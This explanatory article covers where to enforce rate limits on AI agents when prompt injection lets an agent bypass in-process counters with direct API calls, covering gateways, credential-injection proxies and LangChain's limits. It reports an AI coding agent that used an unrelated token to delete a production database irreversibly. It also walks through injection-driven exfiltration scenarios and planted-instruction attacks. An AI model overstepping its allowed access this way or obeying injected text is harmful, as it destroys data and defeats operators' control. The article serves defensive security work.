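# Enforcing AI agent rate limits at the API gateway when prompt injection can issue direct API calls

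## Prompt injection, rate limits and API gateways

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out in a loop. Many of those actions are calls to an API (application programming interface), through which one piece of software accepts requests from another, such as to fetch an order, send an email or delete a file. Developers often cap the number of calls an agent may make, and it is easiest to do this in the agent's own program. That works as long as every call goes through the program. An attacker who gets text into the model's input can sometimes make the agent send its requests by another route, so that they are not counted towards the cap. One proposed remedy is to move the cap to an API gateway, a separate server that checks requests against rules and forwards those it allows, and to raise alerts based on the traffic that arrives there.

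### The agent loop and the direct call

For example, a shop might run a support agent that reads customers' tickets and has one function, get_order, which fetches an order from the shop's orders API.

The agent's program first sends the model a block of text containing the developer's instructions, the ticket, and a description of get_order. If the model's reply names get_order and an order number in the agreed format, it is a tool call, which is a request to run a function the developer has defined. The orders API receives no request until the program parses the reply and runs get_order, which attaches the shop's API key and sends an HTTP request. The program then adds the result to the block of text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

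The ticket is the weak point because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Wagner (2026), in *What is Prompt Injection?*, classifies injections by where the malicious text appears. A direct injection is in the prompt the user types. An indirect injection is in other content the model processes, such as a web page, an error log or a PDF, even if the user uploaded the PDF. A ticket that ends with an instruction to fetch every order in the database is therefore an indirect injection. Wagner cites a scan by Google researchers of a public archive of web pages, in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan, which excluded social media sites, measured how common these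 injections were but not how often agents followed them.

If get_order is its only tool, the hijacked agent can fetch orders it should not, but each fetch still runs the developer's function and any counter inside it. Many agents have broader tools, such as a command line or a code interpreter. The model can then ask for a shell command that runs a script to send a thousand requests to the orders API. Each request is a direct API call, meaning an HTTP request that the agent sends without going through the developer's function. The program registers one shell command, and the counter in get_order stays at zero.

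To make a direct call, the agent needs a way to run code or send arbitrary requests, a network route to the API, and a credential that the API accepts. Defenders can block the call by removing any one of these. The credential is often the easiest to get, since developers commonly leave keys in files or environment variables that any script on the same machine can read.

### Where a limit can sit

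A request on its way from the model to the orders API passes several points at which somebody could count it.

| Place | What a limit there counts | What a hijacked agent with a shell can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nothing. It is a written request to the model to make, say, no more than ten calls a minute | Disregard it |
| The agent's program | Runs of the functions that contain the counter | Send requests by script, or edit the counter if it has write access |
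| An egress proxy, a server that all outbound traffic from the agent's environment must pass through | Outbound connections, or single requests if the proxy decrypts them | Nothing, if the network offers no other way out |
| An API gateway | Requests addressed to the gateway | Call the API behind the gateway, if that API accepts the agent's key |
| The API itself | Requests that arrive under a given key or account | Use another key, if it can find one |

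Deployments go wrong when they don't meet the conditions in the last column. A developer can point an agent at a proxy by setting an environment variable, but a script can unset it. The agent is forced to use the proxy only if a firewall blocks every other way out. A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic can identify the destination and measure the volume, but it can't count the requests without decrypting them, and a single connection may carry hundreds.

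An agent can bypass the gateway if it holds the shop's key and the orders API answers anyone who presents that key. The shop can prevent this by having the API accept traffic only from the gateway. If another company owns the API, the shop may not have that option. It can instead use credential injection, in which a proxy or gateway keeps the real key and adds it to requests as they pass, so the agent never holds a key that would work elsewhere.

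A rate limit enforced by the API itself is the hardest to bypass. But the API's owner sets that limit, usually to protect the service from overload, so it may allow far more calls than the agent's owner would tolerate.

### What a token bucket guarantees

A rate limit caps requests, tokens or connections per unit of time. A token bucket is a common way to enforce one. The bucket's tokens are permits to make requests, unrelated to the fragments of text that language models process. The bucket holds up to B permits and refills at a rate r. Each request uses one permit, and requests that arrive when the bucket is empty are refused. Permits that arrive when the bucket is full are discarded.

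The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Take any interval of length T and let b be the number of permits in the bucket when it begins. At most rT permits arrive during the interval. The bucket cannot go below zero, so the number of requests it admits, N, cannot exceed what was there plus what arrived:

N ≤ b + rT ≤ B + rT

The second step holds because the bucket never contains more than B. The bound applies wherever the interval starts. An attacker can reach it (rounded down to a whole number) by emptying a full bucket at once and then taking each permit as it appears.

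Suppose the shop sets B = 20 and r = 10 a minute. In an hour the limiter admits at most 20 + 10 × 60 = 620 requests. If a script tries a hundred requests a second, it makes 360,000 attempts in that hour, and the limiter rejects 359,380 of them. B matters most over short spans. In the first minute, up to 30 requests can get through, rather than the 10 someone might expect from the refill rate alone.

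If the shop has 100,000 orders and each request returns one, the unlimited script copies them all in under 17 minutes. Behind the limiter it needs almost seven days, which is long enough for somebody to notice. But many APIs return results in pages, and at a hundred orders a page the attacker needs only 1,000 requests, so the limiter delays the attack by 98 minutes. The limiter bounds the number of requests exactly in both cases, but how much protection this gives depends on what one request can do.

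The hourly maximum also depends on which callers' requests share a bucket. If the gateway keeps a separate bucket for each key and the agent obtains ten keys, the maximum becomes 6,200 requests.

The gateway normally refuses a request with HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests", often with a header that gives the number of seconds to wait. A well-behaved client waits, but a hijacked agent's script may keep sending requests. This gains it nothing, because the gateway does not forward refused requests and they use no permits. The limit depends on the gateway blocking requests, not on the client obeying the 429, so a counter that returns 429 on one route leaves every other route open.

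Unlike a rate limit, a quota caps a cumulative total, such as requests per day or spending per month. The shop's bucket would admit up to 14,420 requests in a day, and about as many every day after that. A quota of 1,000 a day prevents this, but without a rate limit, an attacker could use all 1,000 in the first ten seconds after the quota resets.

Spending quotas have a further weakness. Microsoft argues, in an article on controlling the cost of agents, that a monthly budget cap cannot stop a runaway agent because the cap acts on a total that is known only after the run that overspent has finished. This criticism applies to caps that work from billing records, but less to quotas in general, since a gateway that counts requests as they pass can immediately refuse any over the limit. However, the exact price of a call to a language model is unknown until the model has finished answering, so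 a spending cap will overshoot by the cost of calls still in progress unless the gateway reserves the maximum cost beforehand.

Excessive API calls can do harm even without an attacker. Khan (2026), in *An Empirical Catalog of 63 LLM-Agent Budget-Overrun Incidents*, describes how a single retry loop can run up thousands of dollars in charges before an operator notices. A counter inside the agent's program can handle this kind of accident if the loop runs through the functions the counter covers.

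### What OWASP recommends

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a volunteer community that publishes ranked lists of security risks, which many companies use as checklists. It has one list for applications built on language models and another for agents.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. The consequences range from an unavailable service to theft of the model's behaviour through mass querying. They include "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill for a service that charges by use. OWASP recommends rate limits and user quotas on the requests that "a single source entity" can make in a given period. It also recommends timeouts, a cap on queued and total actions, monitoring for unusual consumption, and a sandbox that restricts the model's access to network resources,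 internal services and APIs.

Most of OWASP's advice concerns users who flood the model with prompts. In the shop's case, the hijacked agent is itself the source entity, and it floods other people's APIs. The advice on sandboxes is the most relevant, since it concerns what the model can reach.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on August 3. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the changes, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. The new entry focuses on how one cheap, well-chosen prompt can trigger a very expensive computation. Invicti says that counting requests is therefore no longer enough, and that the entry recommends token-aware cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when its behaviour crosses a threshold. A token bucket can provide token-aware cost control if each request uses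 permits in proportion to its cost. The bound B + rT then applies to cost instead of the number of requests.

Prompt injection remains first in OWASP's top ten, but that ranking rests on expert opinion. OWASP gave three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Invicti notes that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incidents alone. The list's editors attribute this to good defences, which keep clean exploits out of the databases. That may be right, but it is also possible that these databases mostly record flaws in products and miss attacks that hijack a single company's agent.

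Whatever the ranking, the editors advise developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that a fooled model breaks nothing important. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, said much the same when OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, a specification for enforcing controls on agents while they run. He wants enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

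The second entry in OWASP's December 2025 list of risks for AI agents is tool misuse and exploitation, which Microsoft describes as misusing legitimate tools through, among other things, unsafe chaining and ambiguous instructions. Its remedies focus more on which calls an agent may make than on how many. Aikido, a security vendor, lists rate limits among the mitigations for a different risk, cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to other systems.

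Zuplo's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* argues that at least half of the ten risks can be mitigated at the gateway, because every tool call is ultimately an API request. Zuplo sells gateways, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. For tool misuse, it proposes checking each call against a schema, giving each agent access only to the endpoints it needs, and refusing a delete request unless a header confirms that a human approved it.

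These are sensible measures, but the premise is too strong, because a shell command that wipes a local directory is a tool call that never touches an API. Zuplo also treats unexpected code execution, the fifth risk on the list, as outside the gateway's scope and leaves it to the application's developers, even though code execution is what lets an agent bypass a gateway. An agent that writes its own HTTP requests can also set the approval header itself, so the header is evidence of approval only if it contains something the agent cannot forge, such as a signature from the approval system.

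### The reference monitor

Advice to apply a rate limit does not settle where to enforce it, but computer security researchers had a general answer to that question half a century ago.

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel for advice. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's conclusions. The panel was worried about a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. Perimeter defenses don't stop him because he is already inside the system. A hijacked agent with a shell is in much the same position.

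Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, every reference must invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

Anderson reasoned from the second requirement that any program that can run with the check suspended is part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In the shop, the shell can reach the orders API without passing the counter in get_order. By Anderson's rule, the limiter therefore includes the shell, the agent's program and the language model that drives them both. A large language model meets neither condition, because an attacker can steer it with a support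 ticket and nobody can analyse and test it completely.

Anderson used the rule to criticize a commercial system of the time, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of it ran with the register's check switched off, so the check was not always in force. The operating system itself also failed to qualify as the checking mechanism, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test teams had already broken into it.

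He thought a secure system for database queries was feasible even on Honeywell's machines, provided that it checked every reference to the database and that its users could do nothing except query. If users could write general programs, that assurance was lost. He also worried that somebody might plant a trap door in the underlying software, which is still a risk. An agent whose only tool is get_order resembles the query system, so a counter in its program may reliably limit its calls. An agent with a shell can write general programs, so the same counter no longer offers that assurance.

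Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* called the second requirement complete mediation, the name it still has: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They said this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. For a gateway, this means that a limit per agent is only as good as the credentials that tell agents apart. They also said designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For example, a gateway that uses such a shortcut might keep accepting a key for five minutes after it has been revoked.

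Their argument for small mechanisms explains why a way around a rate limiter can go unnoticed for so long. They observed that mistakes that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, because normal use seldom includes attempts to take such a path. A developer who tests the shop's agent by asking it for sixty orders in a minute will see the counter stop it every time, but this tests only get_order and not API calls made from the shell.

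Saltzer and Schroeder also used the term "mistake-prevention" for features that stop accidents but not a determined user. Many systems with no real protection contain such features, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that these systems provide any security. The limits that agent frameworks supply as middleware fit this description when the agent can also run its own code. These limits are still useful against the runaway retry loops in Khan's catalogue.

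Not all of their principles favour a gateway. One is to minimise mechanisms that many users share and all depend on, because a flaw in one harms everyone at once. A gateway in front of every agent in a company is such a mechanism, and if it also holds all the keys, it is an attractive target. Another principle is that a system should deny access by default, so that its errors show up as refusals. A rate limiter that loses contact with its counter must either refuse requests or admit them, and operators who fear an outage have reason to admit them.

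For rate limits, the principle implies that a limit constrains a hijacked agent only if the agent can neither avoid nor alter it, a claim that can be tested against real systems. The agent avoids a limit when it reaches the API by a route that has no counter. It alters one when it can change the count, the threshold or the identity under which the gateway counts its requests, for instance because an administrator's key to the gateway is in a file it can read. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A gateway that meets it, with B = 20 and r = 10 a minute, still lets twenty requests through before it refuses any, and an attacker may need only one to delete a database.

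## LangChain's in-process limits and how a direct API call avoids them

LangChain's popular open-source framework for building AI agents includes several limits that a developer can switch on with a few lines of code. They all run in the same program as the agent, so they can only count what passes through that program.

### What the limits count

One of LangChain's in-process limits is a token bucket that the developer attaches to the chat model, so it counts requests to the model's provider but not those the agent's tools send to other APIs. LangChain's reference page, *InMemoryRateLimiter*, gives a default of one request a second and a bucket that holds one permit. When the bucket is empty, the limiter makes the program wait for a permit, whereas a gateway would normally refuse the request. Waiting makes sense because the limiter is meant to keep a cooperative program within the provider's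 limits.

The bucket is a variable in the program's memory, and LangChain warns that the limiter cannot limit requests across different processes. If the shop runs five copies of its agent, each copy has its own bucket, and together they can send requests at five times the intended rate. The limiter also doesn't account for request size, so a one-line prompt and a hundred-page prompt each use one permit.

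A second limit, the tool-call-limit middleware, counts the model's tool calls, either across all tools or for one named tool. Its run limit caps the calls the agent makes in response to one user message and resets with the next message. Its thread limit caps the calls in a whole conversation and needs a checkpointer, a component that saves the agent's state between runs. LangChain lists enforcing rate limits among the middleware's uses, but both limits are quotas because neither tracks time, so an agent with a run limit of 200 can make all 200 calls in the first minute.

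These quotas also apply per run or per conversation. If each support ticket starts a new conversation, an attacker who files ten tickets gets ten full quotas without bypassing any limit.

The Python version keeps its counts in private fields of the agent's state. Supermodel Tools' *tool_call_limit.py*, which reproduces the source code, shows a dictionary that maps each tool's name to a number, with a special entry for all tools combined. According to LangChain's *toolCallLimitMiddleware*, the JavaScript version counts the tool calls in the message history, or those since the last human message for a run limit. A lookup that the program silently retries twice would therefore count as one call, although the API receives three requests.

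At the limit, the middleware by default blocks the excess calls, returns an error message to the model and lets everything else continue. The developer can instead set it to raise an exception, which stops the run, or to end the run with an explanatory message. LangChain's guide restricts that last option to when the model has called a single tool, but the reference describes it as skipping any other pending calls, so a developer who relies on it should test it on the installed version.

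The default may be a problem if the agent also has a shell. If the developer caps only the order lookup, the model is told at the limit that it can't use the lookup any more, but it still has a command line. A model trying hard to finish its task might write a script to fetch the remaining orders, even without an attack.

### What the limits do well

These limits stop an ordinary loop because they count every call it makes. Suppose the orders API starts returning malformed replies and the agent keeps requesting the same order. With a run limit of five on that tool, the sixth call produces an error message, and the model can tell the customer that the lookup has failed. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* warns that a confused agent can use up its budget for model calls within minutes, and its example sets caps of 50 model calls and 200 tool calls per run. The limits require no extra server and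 add no network delay.

Having the framework supply the limit is also better than having each tool implement its own. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files. Rate-limiting code appeared in 29 of those files across eight modules, with three separate implementations that used different error formats. To add a tool, a developer had to copy in 12 to 15 lines of rate-limit checks. If the developer forgot, the tool would have no limit, even without an attack. The file counts are approximate because Yu searched for typical code patterns, and ZeroClaw is only one framework.

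Yu rebuilt the rate limiting for eight of ZeroClaw's functions as a single shared component, which replaced about 195 lines of code with eight one-line annotations. This makes it much harder to forget to limit a tool. But one of the eight functions runs shell commands. It is capped at 100 runs an hour, and each run can still send as many requests as its script contains.

### Three conditions for a bypass

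A hijacked agent can avoid every limit described so far by calling the API directly if it has a credential, a network route and a way to run code or send requests. An ordinary deployment can easily supply all three.

Developers often deliberately give agents the means to run code. LangChain's shell tool, for example, gives the agent full access to the host machine by default. LangChain recommends this setting only for trusted environments where the agent already runs in a container or virtual machine, and it offers more restrictive alternatives. The shell tool doesn't currently work with LangChain's approval feature, so developers can't use that feature to have a person approve each command. An agent without a shell may still be able to make direct API calls if it has a general web-request tool that lets the model choose the address, headers and body.

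LangChain warns that an agent can read any accessible file or environment variable in its sandbox, including any keys they contain. The shell tool can redact secrets from a command's output before the model reads it, but LangChain notes that this does not stop a command from leaking them when the shell has full host access. Because redaction happens after the command has run, a script could already have used the key in a thousand requests without printing it.

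The network route depends on the sandbox's settings. Code in LangChain's hosted sandboxes can reach any public hostname on any port by default, unless the customer's organisation is on "restricted egress". Restricted egress is the default for customers below the Enterprise tier and allows only a managed list of destinations, such as package registries, GitHub and some model providers. The shop's API would not be on that list. If LangChain exempts the shop, however, code can reach every public host until the shop adds its own list.

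When all three conditions hold, one shell command is enough to bypass the in-process limits. If the command runs a script that sends 1,800 requests straight to the API, the count toward the lookup cap stays at zero and the overall tool-call count is one. The limiter on the model counts about two requests, one that produced the command and one that passed back its result.

Which of the three conditions to remove depends on the agent. A support agent probably doesn't need a shell, so removing it is the easiest fix. A coding agent needs one, so its owner has to address the credential and the network instead.

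### The theft of 90,000 records

Suppose the shop's support agent has a second function, which searches a database of 90,000 customer records through another company's API. The function always requests 50 records at a time, and the developer has put a limiter inside it that allows ten lookups a minute. The API provider separately limits the shop's key to 600 requests a minute.

An attacker who controls the agent but can only use this function needs 1,800 lookups to copy the database. At ten a minute, that takes 180 minutes. If the agent can also run a script with the key, only the provider's quota applies, and the same 1,800 requests take three minutes.

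Now suppose the shop enforces the cap in a gateway that the script can't bypass, with a bucket of B = 20 permits that refills at r = 10 a minute. The script uses the first 20 permits at once and waits 178 minutes for the other 1,780, so calling the API directly saves the attacker two minutes compared with using the original function.

Besides counting, the function fixed the number of records per request at 50, but a script that writes its own requests can set a different number. If the API accepts up to 1,000 records per request, the attacker needs only 90 requests. Twenty go through immediately and the other 70 take seven minutes.

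| Route to the API | Records per request | Requests needed | Time to copy 90,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's function, 10 lookups a minute | 50 | 1,800 | 180 minutes |
| Direct calls, 600 a minute | 50 | 1,800 | 3 minutes |
| Gateway, B = 20 and r = 10 a minute | 50 | 1,800 | 178 minutes |
| The same gateway | 1,000 | 90 | 7 minutes |

The gateway therefore has to limit the page size as well as the rate. It can refuse any request for more than 50 records. If a request doesn't specify a number, the gateway should refuse it or set the number to 50, because the API's default may be higher.

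The gateway could instead count records, using a bucket that holds 1,000 permits and refills at 500 a minute. Each request would take one permit per record, so a request for 50 records would take 50 permits and a request for 1,000 would empty the bucket. The theft would then take 178 minutes at either page size. The gateway should deduct permits for the number of records requested, and do so before it forwards the request. If it waits to count the records in the response, a script can send many large requests at once and collect all the answers before the gateway deducts permits for the first.

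Even then the attacker gets the whole database in under three hours, and the delay helps only if somebody notices in time. A daily quota limits how much the attacker can take each day. If the agent never needs more than 300 lookups on its busiest day, a quota of 300 limits the first day's theft to 15,000 records.

### Credential injection

The shop can make the gateway unavoidable in three steps, starting with credential injection. The agent's code sends its request with a placeholder key or no key. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination against its rules and either blocks the request or adds the real key and forwards it.

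Several companies have built versions of this. Cloudflare lets developers attach a handler to a hostname, and the handler can log, change or cancel each request and add the secret. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a system that gives the sandbox a stand-in token for each provider. An attacker who steals one of these tokens can't use it at the provider's API, because only the proxy can exchange it for the real key. By default, the sandbox won't start if the proxy isn't running. An operator can change that setting so that the sandbox starts anyway, with the real keys inside it.

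Credential injection doesn't restore the cap by itself. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, argues that an agent needs the effect of a credential, which is the ability to call a particular API, but doesn't need to possess the credential. A hijacked agent has that ability too. Its script can send 600 requests a minute with a placeholder, and the proxy will add the real key to every one. But requests now work only if they pass through the proxy, so the shop should put its counter and its page-size check there.

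To add a key or do either of these jobs, the proxy has to decrypt and re-encrypt each request. Anthropic explains that this works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw, 2026), by an engineer at the AI company V7, lists five environment variables that tell different programs where to find the certificate. If the developer misses one, some program will fail with a certificate error, and the agent may turn off certificate checks to get past it. Anthropic also describes a way to avoid decryption, in which the agent calls a tool and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request.

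LangChain's proxy can restrict a key to certain paths on a host, so the shop could have it add the key only to record searches. But the proxy matches these rules against the path, not the query string (the part of a web address after the question mark), where many APIs put the page size. Such a rule would treat a request for 1,000 records the same as a request for 50.

Amazon's cloud credentials are harder to move out of the sandbox because each request must carry a signature computed with the secret key, so swapping a token in a header doesn't work. Nous Research lists this as a gap and warns that if Amazon keys are present, the sandbox holds the real ones. LangChain's proxy avoids this problem by computing the signature itself.

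### A single route and a closed API

The second step is to make the gateway the only way out of the sandbox. simedw made three attempts at this. The first relied on environment variables, which a script can ignore. The second used an internal Docker network, which has no default route to the internet. But DNS still worked inside the sandbox, and an agent can leak data through the hostnames it looks up. The sandbox could also reach other ports on the proxy's container, services on the host machine and, unless IPv6 was blocked, anything reachable over IPv6.

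The version V7 uses in production has firewall rules that allow traffic only to the proxy's address and port. The firewall drops name lookups, and the proxy resolves hostnames itself. This works only if the agent can't change the firewall, so the sandbox must not have administrator rights over the network. The firewall also caps new connections, but the proxy still needs to count requests.

Anthropic describes a container with no network connection, whose only link to the outside is a socket file that leads to a proxy on the host. For cloud deployments, it suggests a private subnet with a firewall that blocks all outbound traffic except to the proxy.

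Each of the first two steps partly makes up for gaps in the other. Nous Research relies on environment variables for routing, and it admits that a program that opens its own connection could bypass the proxy. Such a program would reach the API with a stand-in token, which the API would reject. The Amazon keys are the dangerous case because the sandbox may hold a real key and also have a way around the proxy. OpenClaw's documentation says more generally that a credential proxy is no substitute for process and network isolation.

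The third step is to have the API refuse calls that don't come from the gateway. This blocks calls made with keys that leaked before the shop built the gateway, perhaps through an old log or a developer's laptop. If the shop runs the API, it can accept connections only from the gateway's address or require a certificate that only the gateway holds. The customer database belongs to another company, so the shop must ask whether the provider can restrict a key to particular addresses. If not, the shop should cancel the old key when it installs the gateway and store the new one only in the gateway.

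The shop can test the setup by trying to break it. A test script in the sandbox should fail to reach the API directly by hostname, by numeric address and over IPv6. The API should reject a valid key sent from a machine outside the gateway. In a burst of requests, the gateway should start refusing them after the twentieth.

These steps control how requests reach the API, but the protection they give depends on the rules applied along that route. Anthropic notes that an agent can still send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist, and a later case depends on a proxy that checked only the destination.

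### Why keep both layers

Limits in the agent's program are still useful with a gateway in place, because they can use information the gateway often doesn't have. LangChain passes data such as the user's ID and session details into each run, where tools and middleware can read it. The shop's lookup function can use this data to refuse any record that doesn't belong to the customer who wrote the ticket. It can also limit lookups to five per ticket, because the program can detect where one ticket ends and the next begins.

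A gateway receives an HTTP request and any identity attached to it. simedw gives each run a short-lived token that identifies the customer and the run's permissions to the proxy, which is enough to give every run its own rate-limit bucket. LangChain's proxy can send a credential service the identity of the requesting sandbox and the user who created it, but it omits the user if the sandbox was created with a shared service key. In the shop, the creator would probably be the shop's own software, so the gateway could not determine whose ticket the agent was reading.

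The gateway can also make a legitimate task fail by refusing requests when an agent is busy, whereas a limiter inside the lookup function can make the program wait. LangChain's tool-retry middleware retries twice by default, waiting about one second before the first retry and about two before the second. A gateway that allows ten requests a minute adds a permit every six seconds, so all three attempts can arrive when none is available.

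The in-process limit should be slightly stricter than the gateway's, say nine lookups a minute against ten. If several copies of the agent share the gateway's bucket, they have to divide the nine lookups between them. Lookups made through the function then never exhaust the gateway's bucket, so a refusal by the gateway suggests that something is calling the API directly.

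## The PocketOS deletion: one direct API call

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. The agent chose to do this while trying to fix something else, without any prompt injection. It deleted the database with a single direct API call, the same route a hijacked agent would use.

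### What happened

PocketOS and Railway, the company that hosted its database, have both published accounts of the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours afterward, when he didn't know whether he would get the data back. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway after it had recovered the data. Crane and Abdelwahab blame different things but reproduce the same request.

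The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk where Railway stores a service's data. According to Crane, the agent searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. He had created that token to add and remove custom domains. The agent used it in a one-line command for curl, a program that sends HTTP requests, to call the volumeDelete operation in Railway's API. The agent already had a shell and a network route to the API, so the token was the only other thing it needed to make a direct call.

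The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

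When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the mistake would have been easy to make because the request identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and contains no environment name.

### The safeguards on each route

PocketOS relied partly on written rules, both Cursor's and its own. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Read literally, it covers only git, a program that tracks versions of code, and not requests to a hosting company. A broader rule might have worked better, but the model could still have broken it. Crane quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop commands that would destroy production environments. He doesn't say how he had configured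 them, so the incident is clearer evidence against the written rules than against the guardrails.

Railway's dashboard had much stronger protection, which Abdelwahab describes in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The user stages the deletion and then deploys it. The server checks that the user is an administrator and requires a second login factor if the account has one. It then emails the administrators and waits 48 hours before destroying the volume, so that somebody can cancel.

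In that post's code, the function that deletes a volume has a risky default. It deletes the volume immediately unless it receives a user, the ID of a staged change and a flag requesting the delay. A call from outside the dashboard may have no staged change to refer to. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the API's volumeDelete used this function, but the design goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system's errors should result in refusals.

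Railway's command-line tool requires confirmation before it deletes a volume, but the --yes option skips this step. According to its current documentation, the tool blocks AI agents from deleting individual files from a volume, but the documentation mentions no such restriction on deleting the whole volume. Railway may have added some of these checks after April, and an agent with a token can avoid them all by calling the API with curl.

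| Route | Check before the deletion | Time to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's agent | Written rules, which the model can disregard | None |
| Railway's dashboard | Staged change, administrator rights, second factor if configured | 48 hours |
| Railway's command-line tool | Confirmation, which --yes skips | None documented |
| Railway's API on 24 April | A valid token | None |
| Railway's API since the incident | A valid token | 48 hours |

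The 48-hour delay had the same weakness as LangChain's in-process limits, because it covered only requests that took the expected route. According to Railway's *Public API*, the dashboard runs on the public API, so both kinds of deletion passed through a point Railway controlled. But Railway had attached the delay to one operation, and the agent called another. In the company forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway employee confirmed this in a reply to sungkhum.

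The gap was dangerous for people too. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes using volumeDelete on 13 April to remove one of two conflicting volumes and choosing the wrong one, which held the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the API bypasses the dashboard's safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. Abdelwahab later called the operation a "legacy endpoint", but in mid-April Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still presented it as the ordinary way to delete a volume and warned that the data would be permanently lost.

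### Where the accounts differ

The main disagreement is over the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had account scope, the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. A January copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* supports him on the existence of narrower tokens, since it already describes project tokens that work in only one environment.

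But a project token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane needed to manage domains, and if these included the production site's domains, the token had to work in production. Railway doesn't describe any project token that can change a domain but can't delete a volume. Railway did have scoped tokens, contrary to Crane's claim, but it probably lacked the kind he needed, one restricted by operation.

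Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane says they were lost because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Both could be right if PocketOS lost every backup it could reach and Railway restored the data from its own copies. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that Railway used the disaster backups and that the restoration took about an hour. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the recovery took two days. The hour can't include the wait before the restoration began, because Crane still had no answer after 30 hours.

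The agent needed one request to delete the volume. Crane lists a rate limit among the missing safeguards, but Railway already had a general one, set at 1,000 requests an hour according to its January reference. Customers on its Pro plan now get 10,000 an hour and 50 a second.

### Why a request cap would not have helped

Even a token bucket with B = 1 that refilled once a day would have allowed this deletion, unless the agent had already used the day's permit. To be sure of stopping the first deletion, a gateway has to ban deletions, either by setting their limit to zero or by requiring more permits for a deletion than the bucket can hold.

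Neither account says whether the agent sent other requests first, for example to look up the volume's ID. If it did, a very strict limit could have delayed the deletion by a few minutes or hours, but the agent could have waited and tried again.

A separate cap on deletions would limit the damage when an agent deletes many volumes, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its data in the first deletion. Suppose an agent with an account token decides to delete forty volumes, one request at a time. A limit of 50 requests a second would let it finish in under a second. With a cap of one deletion a day, thirty-nine volumes would remain after the first day. GitHub limits what its agents can write in a similar way.

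The gateway would also have to recognise a deletion. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which the client sends every operation to the same web address and names the operation in the body of the request. A gateway or credential proxy that checks only the address can't distinguish a deletion from a domain change or a harmless lookup. GraphQL also lets a client put several deletions into one request, unless the server forbids it. To cap deletions, the gateway therefore has to read the body of each request and count the deletions in it.

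Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, came to a similar view of rate limits after studying attacks that did use prompt injection. They built a travel website, planted instructions in its comments and images, and asked four web-browsing agents to do ordinary tasks, such as summarising a page. One image contained an instruction to keep refreshing the page until more content appeared, and an agent followed it for several minutes before crashing. A cap on actions would have ended that loop early. In another test, planted instructions made an agent post a confession on Twitter that its user had stolen money. The damage came from one post, which any cap that lets an agent post at all would allow.

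Shapira and colleagues conclude that rate limiting "may not prevent a single high-impact action" but makes sustained abuse harder and helps expose loops. This is their judgement, as they did not test the defence. They also list rate limiting as relevant to attacks that switch on a user's camera or steal passwords, which seems to overstate its value because such attacks can succeed in a few steps.

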